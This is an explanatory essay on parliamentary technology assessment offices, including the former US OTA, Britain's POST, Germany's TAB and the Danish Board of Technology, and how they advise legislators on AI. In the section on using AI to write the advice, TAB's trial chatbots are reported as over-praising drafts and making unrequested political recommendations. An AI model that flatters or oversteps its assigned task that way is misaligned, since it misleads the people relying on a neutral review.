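# Parliamentary technology assessment offices as advisers on AI

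## What parliamentary technology assessment offices do

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform decisions about the technology. A parliamentary technology assessment office does this work mainly for a legislature, either from inside it or under a mandate from it. The best-known example is the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which served the US Congress from 1972 until it lost its funding in 1995. Denmark, Britain, Germany and other European countries set up similar bodies from the 1980s on, and several of them now work on AI.

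Technology assessment has no single authoritative definition, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) notes. (The Congressional Research Service, or CRS, answers research questions from members and committees of Congress.) The closest definition in American law is the task Congress gave OTA in 1972, which was to provide "early indications" of the probable benefits and harms of using a technology, in time to affect a decision. The Act also required the office to trace cause and effect where possible, compare alternative methods and programmes, and identify where more research was needed.

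### Why Congress wanted its own source

In the 1960s Congress voted growing sums for research and development, and the experts who testified about these programmes mostly came from the agencies that ran them. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees depended on "the very scientists who will spend the money". Representative Emilio Daddario, who chaired the House subcommittee on science, told a hearing in 1970 that Congress could act as an equal branch of government only if it had technical information that did not come almost entirely from the executive.

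Representative Charles Mosher said more bluntly in the 1972 House debate that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". He wanted members to be able to ask agency witnesses sharper questions, insist on more precise answers and propose alternatives, without handing decisions to scientists. Some opponents disliked the cost of another bureaucracy and thought the job could go to CRS or to the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and investigates for Congress.

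The argument has come back with AI, but the fear now is of dependence on AI companies. Kate Kohn's *I Want My OTA* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the companies' lobbyists carrying draft bills around a Congress that is short of technical staff. The federation is a think tank that wants OTA back, so this is advocacy. Still, the account closely resembles Bartlett's complaint, since in both cases the people who understand the technology best have a stake in the vote.

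### An OTA assessment, step by step

An assessment usually began with informal talks between the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) and a committee's staff. The committee's chair then made a formal request, either alone or on behalf of the senior member of the minority party or a majority of the committee. OTA's board and director could also propose studies. According to OTA's *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, most requests came from the chair and the senior minority member together.

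Staff then checked whether OTA had the resources, whether it could usefully answer the question, and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. If so, the director took a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which made the final decision. The board had three senators and three representatives from each party, so neither party could win a vote without help from the other. The chairmanship alternated between the House and Senate with each new Congress.

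For each major study, OTA set up an advisory panel of experts and stakeholders, which met two or three times to suggest approaches and criticise drafts. Unusually, OTA looked for people who disagreed and did not try to bring them to agreement. The National Academies, the private scientific bodies that also advise Congress, generally assemble experts to reach a consensus recommendation. Members of an OTA panel did not have to agree on a text, and OTA remained responsible for the conclusions.

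The office had about 200 staff, two-thirds of them researchers. About 40 percent of the researchers were hired temporarily for particular studies, and contractors supplied further analysis. Nearly 5,000 outsiders a year took part in panels and workshops.

A draft went to reviewers inside and outside the office, then to the director, and then to the board, which had to authorise release. The requesting committee received the report and all members of Congress received a summary before publication. The process took one to two years. The report set out policy options and their likely effects but did not recommend any of them. In 2006 Jon Peha, a Carnegie Mellon University professor quoted by the Congressional Research Service, said this was because many members "do not want to be told what to do" and prefer a trustworthy account of the pros and cons.

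### From a request to a law: the polygraph study

On 3 February 1983 Jack Brooks and Frank Horton, the chairman and senior minority member, asked OTA on behalf of the House Committee on Government Operations to assess the scientific evidence on polygraph tests, or lie detectors. Federal agencies had raised their use of the polygraph from about 7,000 tests in 1973 to about 23,000 in 1982. In March 1983 the President issued a directive that let agencies investigating leaks of classified information require employees to take a test, and the Defense Department drafted rules for screening people with access to the most secret material.

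The Office of Technology Assessment's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) came out in November, nine months after the letter. It was a technical memorandum, much narrower than a full assessment. At the committee's request, OTA looked only at scientific validity and left aside usefulness, privacy, constitutional rights and ethics. The twelve-member panel followed the usual pattern, and included the president of a polygraph firm, a trade union official, and two psychologists from opposite sides of the scientific dispute, David Lykken and David Raskin. Many outsiders, including people from the FBI, the American Polygraph Association and a civil liberties group, supplied information or commented on drafts.

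OTA concluded that no overall figure for polygraph accuracy was possible, because accuracy depends so much on the examiner, the subject, the questions and the purpose. It found meaningful evidence of validity only for investigations of specific crimes, and it qualified that finding too. It found just four studies directly relevant to employee screening. None had tested the administration's proposed uses, and all had serious design limitations. OTA also warned that screening might label innocent people as deceptive and miss people trained to beat the test.

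Five years later, Congress passed the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, which forbids most private employers to require or request a lie-detector test, with exceptions for security firms, drug manufacturers and investigations of theft, among others. In *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*, an article on the law's background, Cross (1989) put the share of tests it would end at 85 percent. The Act does not apply to government employers, whose testing the committee had originally asked about.

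A speech in the CIA's files shows that legislators used the study. In it, a Senate sponsor of the ban quoted OTA's conclusion that there was "very little research or scientific evidence" for the validity of screening tests, including pre-employment tests. The bill passed the Senate by 69 votes to 27 and the House by 254 to 158, according to the CIA's *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988). It may have helped that Edward Kennedy and Orrin Hatch, the first two sponsors named in the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), knew OTA well; both served on its last board.

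None of this proves that the bill would have failed without OTA, and the case is not typical. According to the Washington Examiner's *Restoring Congress's Brain*, it is difficult to name more than a few OTA reports that clearly influenced legislation, and one could say much the same of CRS.

### OTA on artificial intelligence

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) covered AI in a February 1985 report on information technology research, which two House committees had requested. AI was one of four case studies in the chapter *Selected Case Studies in Information Technology Research and Development*. OTA wrote there that AI's capabilities were "often subject to exaggeration" and that the field had already gone through several waves of optimism and disappointment. About 25 years of research had led to the first real commercial products: expert systems that helped specialists with complex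 decisions, programs that handled ordinary language, and vision systems for robots. These were useful in a limited range of applications. The Defense Department, the main funder, wanted unmanned tanks and systems for managing a battle, which OTA judged far beyond anything then in existence.

OTA worried most about the supply of researchers. A small number of them at a few universities did the basic work, and companies with better equipment were hiring them away from fundamental research and teaching. OTA also feared that expensive failures in industry or defence would discredit the whole field. It called AI's effects on employment and its possible competition with human intellect "profound questions", but its findings deal with research policy. OTA gave Congress a sound account of a young technology and its funding, but said rather little about how the technology might affect society.

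### The end of OTA and the spread of the idea

By the mid-1990s OTA had produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and its annual budget had grown from $2 million to $21.3 million. Congress ended the funding in 1995, and the office closed on 29 September. Congress did not repeal the Act of 1972, so it could revive OTA by appropriating money and appointing a new board and advisory council.

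Governments abroad had widely imitated the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by then, according to *The OTA Legacy*, the archive it left on compact disc. In Germany, for example, the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) has worked for the federal parliament since 1990. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Büro für Technikfolgen-Abschätzung beim Deutschen Bundestag* (2025) lists TAB's publications, which include a June 1994 review of seven OTA studies. In January 1996, a few months after OTA closed, TAB published a similar review of six studies, all from European parliamentary offices.

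European parliaments adopted the idea of the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) but organised the work differently. The Bundestag gives it to a research institute outside its administration, under a fixed-term contract. It wanted access to expertise that already existed in Germany, administrative flexibility and less risk of party-political influence. A steering group with one member from each party group prepares the choice of topics. It decides by consensus, so any party group can block a study, whereas OTA needed only a majority of its board.

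These bodies cooperate through the European Parliamentary Technology Assessment network (EPTA), which had 26 member institutions in early 2025, according to TAB's *Technikfolgen abschätzen für Parlament und Gesellschaft* (2025). EPTA's report for 2024 dealt with AI and democracy. Some associate members are outside Europe, and the projects that EPTA lists as new range from a German study of AI agents to an American study of medical wearables. The former Danish Board of Technology is also an associate. It was a statutory body, became a private foundation after 2012, and is now called Democracy X, according to EPTA's *Denmark*.

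The last two bodies in the comparison are Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) and the GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA), which dates from 2019.

| | OTA (US) | Danish Board of Technology | POST (UK) | TAB (Germany) | GAO's STAA (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1972 | 1986 | 1989 | 1990 | 2019 |
| Legal position | Agency of Congress under its own Act | Statutory body until 2012, then private foundation | Office of both Houses of Parliament | Unit of a research institute, under contract with the Bundestag | Team inside an agency of Congress |
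| Who governs | Twelve legislators, split evenly by chamber and party | The foundation's own board | Board of MPs, peers and outside experts | The Bundestag's research committee | Head of the GAO |
| Who picks topics | Committee chairs, board or director propose; board decides | The foundation | The board | Committees and party groups propose; research committee decides | Congress, by request or mandate |
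| Staff and budget | About 200 staff; $21.3 million in fiscal 1995 | — | — | — | 49 analysts in 2019, with a plan for 140 |
| Usual product | Long assessment with policy options | Projects in which citizens take part | Short briefing | Report with policy options | Technology assessment |
| Present status | Closed; Act still in force | Active as Democracy X | Active | Active | Active |

A dedicated office is only one way for a parliament to get such advice. At POST's request, two British academics, Vicky Ward and Mark Monaghan, mapped how parliaments across the world get it. EPTA's *Parliamentary Science Advice* notes that much of the activity they identified had gone unnoticed.

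### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

David Cash and colleagues, who study how science reaches decision-makers, proposed three tests that apply to any of these arrangements. *From regional climate models to usable information*, a paper on climate science, explains them. Information is salient if it is relevant to its users' needs and helps them decide, which for a legislature means it must also arrive in time. It is credible if it meets scientific standards. It is legitimate if the process that produced it was fair and considered the values and interests of the people concerned.

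It is difficult to pass all three tests at once. Cash and colleagues found in 2003 that "most efforts to enhance one succeed at the expense of the others". Erica Goldman applies this finding to OTA in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026). For example, outside review makes a report sounder but takes months, and a panel that represents every interest is slow to assemble.

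In OTA's early years, board members had their own aides working inside the office. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Kennedy of taking over the agency. In response, the board gave up its role in hiring and in choosing panels. John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept OTA out of partisan fights. In 1984 the office refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

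Goldman concludes that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, because too few members used it. This may be right about the institution as a whole, but "never" is too strong. The polygraph memorandum answered a pressing question in nine months, and legislators used the answer. OTA managed this by leaving out privacy and ethics, though both were part of the debate.

Proposals for advice on AI differ over which of these qualities to prioritize and who should supply them. Supporters of a permanent expert office argue that only a standing staff answerable to all parties can build the necessary knowledge and trust. Advocates of citizen participation hold that decisions about technology are partly decisions about values, on which experts have no special authority. Those who would enlarge existing agencies, chiefly the GAO and CRS in the United States, expect to get the same service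 without the cost of another bureaucracy. Others argue that no new body is needed because universities, national academies and think tanks already offer legislators the analysis they need.

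## The case for a permanent expert office: AI advice in Britain and Germany

In *The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology*, the head of POST argues for a standing office on grounds that would apply to most parliaments (Bennett, 2026). Bennett writes that having its own research service helps a parliament make up for the government's advantage in information and keep knowledge available when an election replaces many of the members. Because POST's staff are impartial officials of Parliament, Bennett adds, members of any party can trust that the work is for their benefit.

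Bennett draws on a systematic review by Ouimet and colleagues (2023) of research on how legislatures use evidence. Ouimet and colleagues reported that legislators are more likely to use evidence when they know and trust whoever supplies it. They suggested equipping legislatures with a "neutral strike force" that could quickly check what interest groups and the media tell members. Bennett counts POST as part of Britain's strike force.

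TAB puts more weight on starting early. Since 2013 it has scanned for new developments that may later need a full study or a law, and TAB (2026) compares this work to a seismograph. In 2024 and 2025 it produced 18 topic briefs of about ten pages each. One, which did not depend on anyone drafting a bill, dealt with "large action models", AI agents that carry out tasks in other software for a user.

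These are the offices' own arguments for themselves. The way each of them works, and what it has produced on AI, is better evidence.

### How POST makes a briefing

POST has 13 permanent staff, eight of whom work on research. It belongs to the same team as the House of Commons Library, which briefs members for debates and answers their everyday questions. POST covers subjects where the research is new or particularly complex, according to its *What we do*. It can produce about 30 major briefings a year, most of them called POSTnotes.

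Members of either House, their staff and parliamentary teams can suggest topics to POST. POST adds its own ideas and its board's, then asks Parliament's other research teams whether the work would duplicate theirs and who might use it. Staff shortlist topics by considering how far each briefing would help members do their jobs, whether it would be timely, whether POST's method would add anything, and whether the libraries already cover the subject.

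The board then discusses the proposals. POST's *About our board* lists five MPs and four peers, roughly in proportion to party strength, alongside outside experts and parliamentary officials. One of the MPs, Chi Onwurah, chairs the Commons science committee, so POST hears directly from an important user. But the board only advises, and under POST's *Editorial policy* the head of POST and its authors decide which topics to cover and what to include.

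After announcing a project, POST invites evidence for six to eight weeks. A PhD student on a 13-week fellowship usually does much of the research and drafting, supervised by a permanent member of staff. The fellow spends the first three weeks reading and settling the scope, and holds up to 15 interviews between weeks two and five with academics, companies, public interest groups, civil servants and others. A first draft is ready by week eight.

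Two parliamentary colleagues check the draft for impartiality and clarity. By week ten it goes to outside reviewers, including the board, every named contributor and the relevant government department or regulator. They have ten working days to respond. The head of POST and a professional editor read the final version in week 13. The text can run to 3,600 words plus a summary. Like an OTA report, it makes no recommendations. A briefing typically takes three to six months, compared with one to two years for an OTA assessment.

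This method complicates the argument that a permanent office builds up expertise. POST has little deep technical knowledge of its own, which Bennett presents as an advantage because it lets the office take on any subject. Fellows leave after three months, when they have only just learned about a technology. The office keeps its procedure, its contacts with universities, its supervisors' knowledge of Parliament and an archive going back to 1989.

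### POST's work on AI

POST's *Artificial intelligence (AI) and employment*, published on 23 December 2025, covers how British workplaces use AI and how this affects job opportunities and working conditions. In its 2024 horizon scan, POST had already repeated a point from an older POSTnote that automation could make some clerical work redundant and that women do most clerical work. POST also noted in the scan that London and the South East might gain more jobs than other regions.

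Some of the new note's evidence came from the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW). IFOW surveyed 5,000 UK workers and found that AI had made work more intense. Its index of technological disruption indicated that regions with greater "readiness" for AI saw more job creation when employers automated. AI might therefore bring jobs to an area and still make those jobs harder. Both findings are inconclusive, because the survey measured workers' perceptions, and regions that are ready for AI may be creating jobs for other reasons, such as a better-educated workforce.

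One of the institute's researchers also reviewed the briefing, which is consistent with POST's usual practice of sending a draft to the contributors it names. Such a review should catch any misreading of the contributors' work, but POST depends on its other reviewers for an independent view of whether that work is right.

Most of POST's other recent work on AI covers one application at a time. w4mp's *Are you making the most of POST* (2025), written for MPs' staff, lists two briefings on AI in mental healthcare, one on opportunities and delivery and the other on ethics and regulation. POST's *Digital technologies* includes a March 2026 note on data centres and their environmental effects. In June and July 2026, POST published Rapid Responses, its shorter format, on AI in cyber resilience and on software that estimates a person's age from their face. Two more briefings, listed alongside POST's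 *How could quantum computers undermine digital security?*, cover police use of facial recognition and children's use of screens and AI.

The exception is a note on the future of AI itself, which POST's *Future research* lists as approved on 28 July 2026. POST wants to explain which models developers are building, what they will be able to do and how safe they will be. The scope includes self-improving AI, agents, "world models" that simulate parts of a real environment, and the possibility of artificial general intelligence. Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *New inquiry launched into support for jurors in England and Wales* (2026) passed the call for contributions on to academics, with a deadline of 18 September and publication expected in December.

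Although five months is quick for a reviewed study, it is slow for one about AI. POST also doesn't normally update a briefing after publication, so a member who opens this one in late 2027 will read about the models of 2026.

Parliament has other sources to fill the gap. The House of Commons Library provides introductions to AI safety and to regulation, which are listed with its *AI regulation in the UK*. Parliament also brings in academics through POST for three days a week as "thematic research leads", who help staff with difficult enquiries and briefings on legislation. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary Thematic Research Leads* names Varuna De Silva of Loughborough University as the lead for AI and digital matters from 2024 to 2026. The scheme gives Parliament some of the specialist knowledge POST lacks, but only for a fixed term.

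### TAB: an outside institute and an all-party programme

The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS), part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has run TAB from the start, and two other research institutes have cooperated with it since 2013. The arrangement is not permanent, since Karlsruhe had to reapply to run the office for the contract period that began in 2023.

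The parties chose TAB's current programme together. In spring 2026 Karl Lauterbach, who chairs the research committee, invited topics, and all the party groups and specialist committees sent in a total of about 50 proposals. TAB turned proposals into project plans. The all-party steering group made a preliminary selection, and the committee approved the programme on 24 June. According to TAB, it consists of three full projects and nine short studies, to be carried out by the end of 2027, with topic briefs on six other subjects.

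Several of these concern AI. One study will examine the potential and risks of AI agents. Another will look at "Law as Code", new forms of law-making in which rules are written so that computers can apply them. TAB will also study AI in healthcare and AI's effects on culture, the media and the humanities.

Every party therefore has a stake in the list of studies, which POST's advisory board can't quite guarantee. The drawback is that each group can veto a study. It is difficult to judge how often this happens, since a blocked study leaves no report.

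The best example of TAB's speed is its study of large language models, which the Bundestag commissioned in early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and TAB published the same year. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Riousset, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) summarises the study, which explained the breakthrough in language processing, described possible uses, particularly in education and research, and discussed the systems' inherent limitations and possible harms. A study written so early could only describe most of these effects as possibilities. But the Bundestag could ask for it that soon because TAB already had the staff and the procedure.

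Since then TAB has completed short studies of deepfakes and of the use of staff data in public administration. The deepfakes study covered gaps in the law, possible technical measures, and responses by the state and civil society. By the end of 2025 TAB was also studying AI in education and in local electricity systems, and had a new commission on whether AI combined with biotechnology could help spread biological weapons. That subject is the closest its programme comes to the debate about catastrophic risks from AI.

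TAB's early scanning picked up AI agents in good time, but the parliamentary programme took longer to catch up. TAB described large action models in a topic brief during 2024 or 2025. In November 2025, TAB (2025) barred its own staff, for the time being, from using AI tools that act for them inside password-protected services. The Bundestag approved a full study of agents seven months later.

### The joint report on AI and democracy

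EPTA lets these offices combine what they know. For EPTA's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy* (2024), 19 member and associate bodies in Europe, the United States and Japan each covered the same three topics for their own country or region: AI in political campaigns and public debate, AI in parliaments and public services, and democratic control of the technology. The Norwegian Board of Technology coordinated the work and edited a common summary for a conference with representatives of 27 parliaments.

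The contributors had seen no systematic use of AI to influence elections and no lasting effect on them, though there had been attempts. In April 2024, for example, the Danish People's Party posted a fake video in which the prime minister abolished Christmas. EPTA's members thought it was too early to call the fears exaggerated, because much of this material circulates in closed groups where nobody can measure it. They also warned that exaggerated talk of disinformation could damage trust. They preferred a combination of measures to any single law, including education, labelling and, where necessary, prosecution.

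EPTA advised caution about automating public-service decisions that affect people's lives. It cited an Austrian employment service whose chatbot gave young people different career advice depending on their sex. It also observed that a few companies, mostly American, had the skills, data and computing power to build AI models and to decide how quickly they spread. Many governments were therefore paying for supercomputers and models in their own languages.

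This is useful to a legislator who wants to know what other countries have tried. The French parliament, for instance, was using a language model to summarise amendments and send them to the right committee, which cut a six-to-ten-hour job to 15 minutes. For most of the policies, though, the summary gives no evidence of whether they worked. Seven Danish parties had promised that year to label their deepfakes, so there had been little time to see whether the promise worked.

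### Evidence that legislators use the advice

POST tracks citations of its research. Bennett reports that from January to July 2025 this research was cited in 54 parliamentary debates, committee reports and Library briefings, and in 112 publications outside Parliament. In the first half of the year, POST also helped members and parliamentary teams find outside expertise more than 200 times.

Three members cited POST's research in a July 2025 debate on generative AI in schools. A House of Lords committee cited it in a report on AI and creative technology companies, and the government cited it in a paper on scenarios for AI in 2030. POST also lends fellows to committees, and Bennett gives the Commons science committee's work on AI governance as an example.

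These numbers are harder to interpret. POST did the counting, and the 54 include briefings by its colleagues in the Library. Ouimet and colleagues distinguish evidence that helps someone decide, evidence that changes how someone thinks, and evidence that merely supports a position for strategic reasons. Bennett says committees sometimes quote POST to strengthen a case they are making to the government. But they also use its briefings to choose subjects for inquiries, define terms and explain difficult ideas. The count also misses what members learn from a briefing and use without acknowledgement, or discuss in a private meeting.

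TAB has much better data on its readership than on its influence. Visitors to its website rose from about 50,000 in 2024 to more than 75,000 in 2025, and AI and digitalisation were the leading subjects among its most downloaded publications. TAB acknowledges that such data can't show how closely anyone engaged with the contents. It presented the deepfakes study to the research committee in December 2025, which at least brought the findings to legislators.

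Neither Bennett nor TAB names an AI law that changed because of a report. That doesn't defeat the case for these offices, because few reports can be traced to a law as clearly as OTA's polygraph study, and a good briefing may instead help a committee ask a better question or drop a bad idea. The evidence supports the modest claim that legislators read and cite this work, including the work on AI. How often it changes a decision is unknown. Comparing a committee's questions and draft recommendations before and after a briefing would reveal more than a longer list of citations.

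### Whether the advice arrives in time

The complaint that reports come too late is partly justified. Austria's Institute of Technology Assessment advised parliament in May 2023 to look into generative AI's effects on politics. According to the institute's chapter in the EPTA report, parliament commissioned a study only in spring 2024, and the final version was due in October, a month after the general election. A group of MPs received an interim report in July. The institute had raised the issue early enough, and most of the delay came before parliament commissioned the full study.

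Elections also cause delays. Germany voted early in 2025, the new research committee formed in May, and the all-party group resumed its monthly meetings only in September. TAB remained in place through the election, but several of its finished reports did not come up for acceptance until then.

Both offices have responded with shorter formats, which trade some credibility for salience. Nine of the twelve studies in TAB's new programme are short, and POST's Rapid Responses follow only parts of the full method.

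Bennett admits that POST can't cover every subject on which members need a briefing, and cites a study of research in the UK Parliament by Kenny and colleagues (2017) on the difficulty of meeting demand in time. POST plans to do more without extra parliamentary resources. With the Library, it is developing short evidence reviews that outside experts would help to write. It may also change its placement schemes so that academics can come into Parliament more quickly when members need them, and it wants a database of the questions it has answered. POST expects AI to help with the work, but none of this would give it a permanent team for AI.

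### Using AI to write the advice

POST has already had some success using AI in its own work. For its 2024 horizon scan, it consulted hundreds of experts and used an AI tool to help process their responses. Bennett says this allowed a larger consultation than POST could otherwise have managed. Staff have also tried using AI to review interview notes and summarise long briefings.

TAB has tested the idea more systematically and is less optimistic about saving time. *Generative AI and parliamentary TA* (Mehler, Albrecht and colleagues, 2026) describes two trials. In one, TAB applied topic modelling, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share, to more than 1.2 million social media posts and newspaper items about infrastructure. Generative AI then summarised the topics. The results helped staff check their manual research and find gaps in it. But the collection of texts was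 unbalanced, some results were false, and checking them took a lot of time.

For the other trial, TAB built three chatbots to review drafts, one playing a scientific advisory board, one a policy adviser and one a varied group of citizens. In October 2025 colleagues from other EPTA offices met in Bern and tried them on an EPTA report. The chatbots were good at spotting repetition and hype, and gave useful advice on wording. But they also missed things, praised the text too much and sometimes made unrequested political recommendations, which is a problem for an office that is supposed to be neutral. Some participants thought the chatbots took more time than they saved.

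Mehler and colleagues conclude that AI has so far saved time on small, repetitive tasks such as translation, but no significant time overall on complex ones. They based this on experience with a few tools rather than a controlled comparison. The models have improved since then and should make fewer mistakes for staff to find.

People will still do some of the checking because the offices want them to. TAB's guidelines hold people fully responsible for any AI output they use, and forbid staff to let AI judge the merits of reports or bids. POST insists that people research, draft and review all its work. If members trust these offices because they know who is answering their questions, neither office can give AI much of that work without weakening the case for its existence.

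## The case for involving citizens: the Danish method and its use on AI

POST and TAB can tell a parliament how often a program is wrong about which teenagers will need help, but they cannot settle how many families an authority may wrongly trouble for each child it reaches in time, because that depends on what people value. Supporters of participatory technology assessment therefore want lay citizens to deliberate and judge, alongside experts or in place of them.

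The best-known method comes from Denmark. It assumes that dialogue with citizens about technology is "both possible and necessary" (Andersen and Jæger, 1999, *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences*). *Nations at ease with radical knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) traces the idea to N.F.S. Grundtvig, a nineteenth-century priest and politician. Grundtvig thought that ordinary people understood practical life better than the learned, and that a nation should find the common good by talking together. Danish critics of technology adopted these ideas from the late 1960s. They argued that experts see only part of a problem, whereas lay people can judge for society as a whole.

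Blok (2007) argues in *Experts on public trial* that experts also bring values to their work, often without examining them, and that public questioning can reveal both these values and the experts' disagreements.

### How a consensus conference works

The Danish Board of Technology held 22 consensus conferences between 1987 and 2002, on subjects ranging from food irradiation to electronic surveillance. According to its *Consensus Conference*, staff invited, for example, 1,000 randomly selected adults, then chose a panel of 14 from those who wanted to take part, with as wide a mix as possible of age, sex, education, occupation and home region. Blok explains that a planning committee of six to eight specialists was responsible for the balance between disciplines. A science journalist often wrote the introductory material, which the committee had to approve before the panel received it.

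The panel then met for two weekends. Its members got to know one another, wrote the questions for the conference and helped choose the experts from names the planning committee had suggested.

The conference usually took three days and was open to the public. On the first day, 12 to 15 experts gave talks answering the panel's questions. On the second morning, the panel asked individual experts for more detail, and the audience could ask questions too. The panel spent the rest of the day, and often the evening, drafting a report that all its members could accept. On the last day, it presented the report to the experts, the audience and the press. The experts could correct factual errors but could not change the panel's opinions. The Board then sent the report and the experts' written contributions to members of parliament.

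### A Danish case: putting a price on the environment

In May 2003 the Board held a four-day conference on environmental economics, which puts a money value on things like clean air so that officials can compare costs and benefits. The subject was politically sensitive. The government that took office in 2001 had promised "more environment for money" and set up an institute for cost–benefit analysis under Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom many environmental scientists distrusted.

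The lay panel (usually 14 to 16 people, according to Blok) heard 19 experts, nine of them economists. It concluded that environmental economics could be a useful practical tool if economists stated their uncertainties openly, other disciplines helped design and check the studies, and politicians set the goals. The panel also wrote that "ethical considerations should not be left to economists".

One exchange shows how lay questioning can extend to technical assumptions. An environmental sociologist proposed a discount rate of zero. The discount rate determines how much less a benefit counts because it comes later, so at zero a benefit to people a century from now would count as much as one today. The economists had to defend their own rates, which revealed that they disagreed with each other. The panel reported this disagreement. It also adopted some of the sociologist's points on ethics almost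 word for word, which suggests that one persuasive speaker can have great influence.

The political result was disappointing because Parliament's group on environmental policy did not discuss the report. The Board's project coordinator told Blok this was unusual. Blok thinks it happened because the government had already committed itself to environmental economics.

### What members of parliament made of the method

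*Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment* (Joss, 1998) is the main early study of the conferences' influence. Joss surveyed members of the Danish parliament by post, interviewed some of them in depth, and polled a representative sample of the public on whether they had heard of the conferences. Joss concluded that citizen participation can help elected institutions assess technology but can't replace their own assessment, and that it is more likely to work where civil society is strong and articulate.

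Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology* gives figures from an unnamed "recent European study" of the same question, possibly Joss's. Three-quarters of members of parliament knew about consensus conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13 percent of the members who knew the method, or about one in ten of all members, thought it sometimes led to parliamentary debates, laws or other initiatives. These figures reflect members' opinions, not a record of what parliament did, but they suggest that ignorance of the method probably doesn't explain its weak influence.

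There were some successes. After the first conference, in 1987, parliament decided not to fund animal gene technology in a research programme. The Board also credits a conference with the ban on using gene tests in hiring and insurance. In what seems to be the same case, Heierbacher reports that a panel objected to blood tests for job applicants, parliament discussed the matter, and employers lost the right to require such tests in 1992, "partly due to" the conference.

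Foreign admirers made larger claims. The sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2007 that the conferences had directly influenced parliamentary decisions. Horst and Irwin looked more closely and found it very hard to identify recommendations that had gone straight into policy. Timing was part of the problem. Heierbacher reports that the Board's work often reached parliament years before members took up an issue, or a few months after they had decided it. Members made more use of the public hearings with expert speakers that the Board began to organise for them in 1995. These hearings took half a day or a day and needed only one or two months' notice.

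### Criticisms of the method

Fourteen people can't represent a country, and those who accept the invitation are probably more interested in the subject than those who ignore it. This would be a serious fault in an opinion poll, but Blok compares the panel to a jury, which is useful because it has heard the evidence. The objection is stronger when someone presents the panel's verdict as the will of the people.

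The organisers' influence is harder to dismiss. They choose the subject, the reading and the list of possible experts. In 2003 the introductory material was based on the assumption that environmental economics would become more influential, and Blok thinks this helps explain why the panel attached conditions instead of rejecting it. The experts also didn't include a self-declared ecological economist, who might have challenged the whole idea of nature as capital. Blok doesn't accuse the Board of bias, since it was trying to avoid a for-or-against quarrel and outright rejection would have been politically naive. Still, *The Danish consensus conference model in Switzerland and France*, which covers a Swiss conference on electricity and a French one on genetically modified crops, both in 1998, similarly concludes that how democratic such an event is depends heavily on how the organisers frame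 the issue. The panel's right to write its own questions is only a partial safeguard, because the questions have to be about the organisers' subject.

Critics also worry about the pressure to agree. Horst and Irwin cite Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who asked why policymakers should find a consensus more useful than an account of where people disagree. Blok replies that these events are also "expert dissent conferences", as the argument over the discount rate showed. But this answers the criticism only for the experts. Since there are no records of the panel's private discussions, outsiders can't tell how much its members gave up to agree on a common text.

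Horst and Irwin accept that the conferences' link with lawmaking is weak but deny that direct influence on policy is the only test of their value. In their view, the conferences also sustain a Danish ideal of deciding things together. This is a good reason for a country to hold them but a weaker one for a parliament to pay for them as advice. In 2011 the Danish parties agreed to stop funding them.

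### Why Denmark ended the Board's act

The first Board, founded in 1986, was a temporary statutory body. An act of 1995 replaced it with an independent institution that advised both parliament and government. The act, reprinted in the 2012 bill to repeal it (Folketinget, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*), let the Board choose its own topics and methods, with an emphasis on involving the public directly. It also barred members of parliament from the governing board. This protected the Board's independence but gave the parties little stake in its programme, whereas German parties choose TAB's studies together. Parliament rarely asked for projects, and according to Heierbacher the Board had to keep reminding members that it existed.

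A new government nearly closed the Danish Board of Technology in 2002. The prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, attacked a "tyranny of experts" in a New Year speech, and three weeks later the Board was on a list of bodies to abolish, even though it saw itself as a voice for citizens. It survived with less money. The last consensus conference it held before Horst and Irwin wrote was in 2005, as part of a European project with outside funding, so the method had fallen out of use in Denmark well before the act ended.

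On 15 November 2011 the government and all the main opposition parties agreed to add 300 million kroner to the national research reserve. They found part of the money by cancelling the Board's grant, which was 10.5 million kroner that year. EPTA (2011) protested three days later in an open letter to the Danish parliament, warning that closing the Board could cut Denmark off from international work in the field.

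The research minister, Morten Østergaard, insisted in a reply to the parliamentary research committee that the decision was a necessary change of priorities and no criticism of the Board's work (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, *Svar på L 79*, 2012). The committee praised the Board's independence, impartiality and new thinking, but still recommended repeal (Folketinget, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet*, 2012). The grant was about 1 percent of the enlarged reserve, so although there is no reason to doubt that the parties wanted the money for research, they can't have valued the Board's advice very highly.

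A private foundation took over in June 2012 and had to compete for work on ordinary market terms. In *L 79, endeligt svar på spørgsmål 3*, Østergaard ruled out a fixed state grant because it would defeat the purpose of the closure. The committee welcomed future cooperation as long as it placed no set claim on parliament's resources. Parliament no longer had an adviser with a legal duty to report to it every year, though it could hire or listen to the foundation if it wished.

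Some contact has continued. In September 2023 the foundation wrote to parliament's digital committee and met with it to discuss citizen involvement in technology policy. Answering for the government as digital minister, Bjerre (2023, *DIU Alm.del*) called the foundation's experience very relevant, but gave an advisory council of experts as the main example of what the government was already doing.

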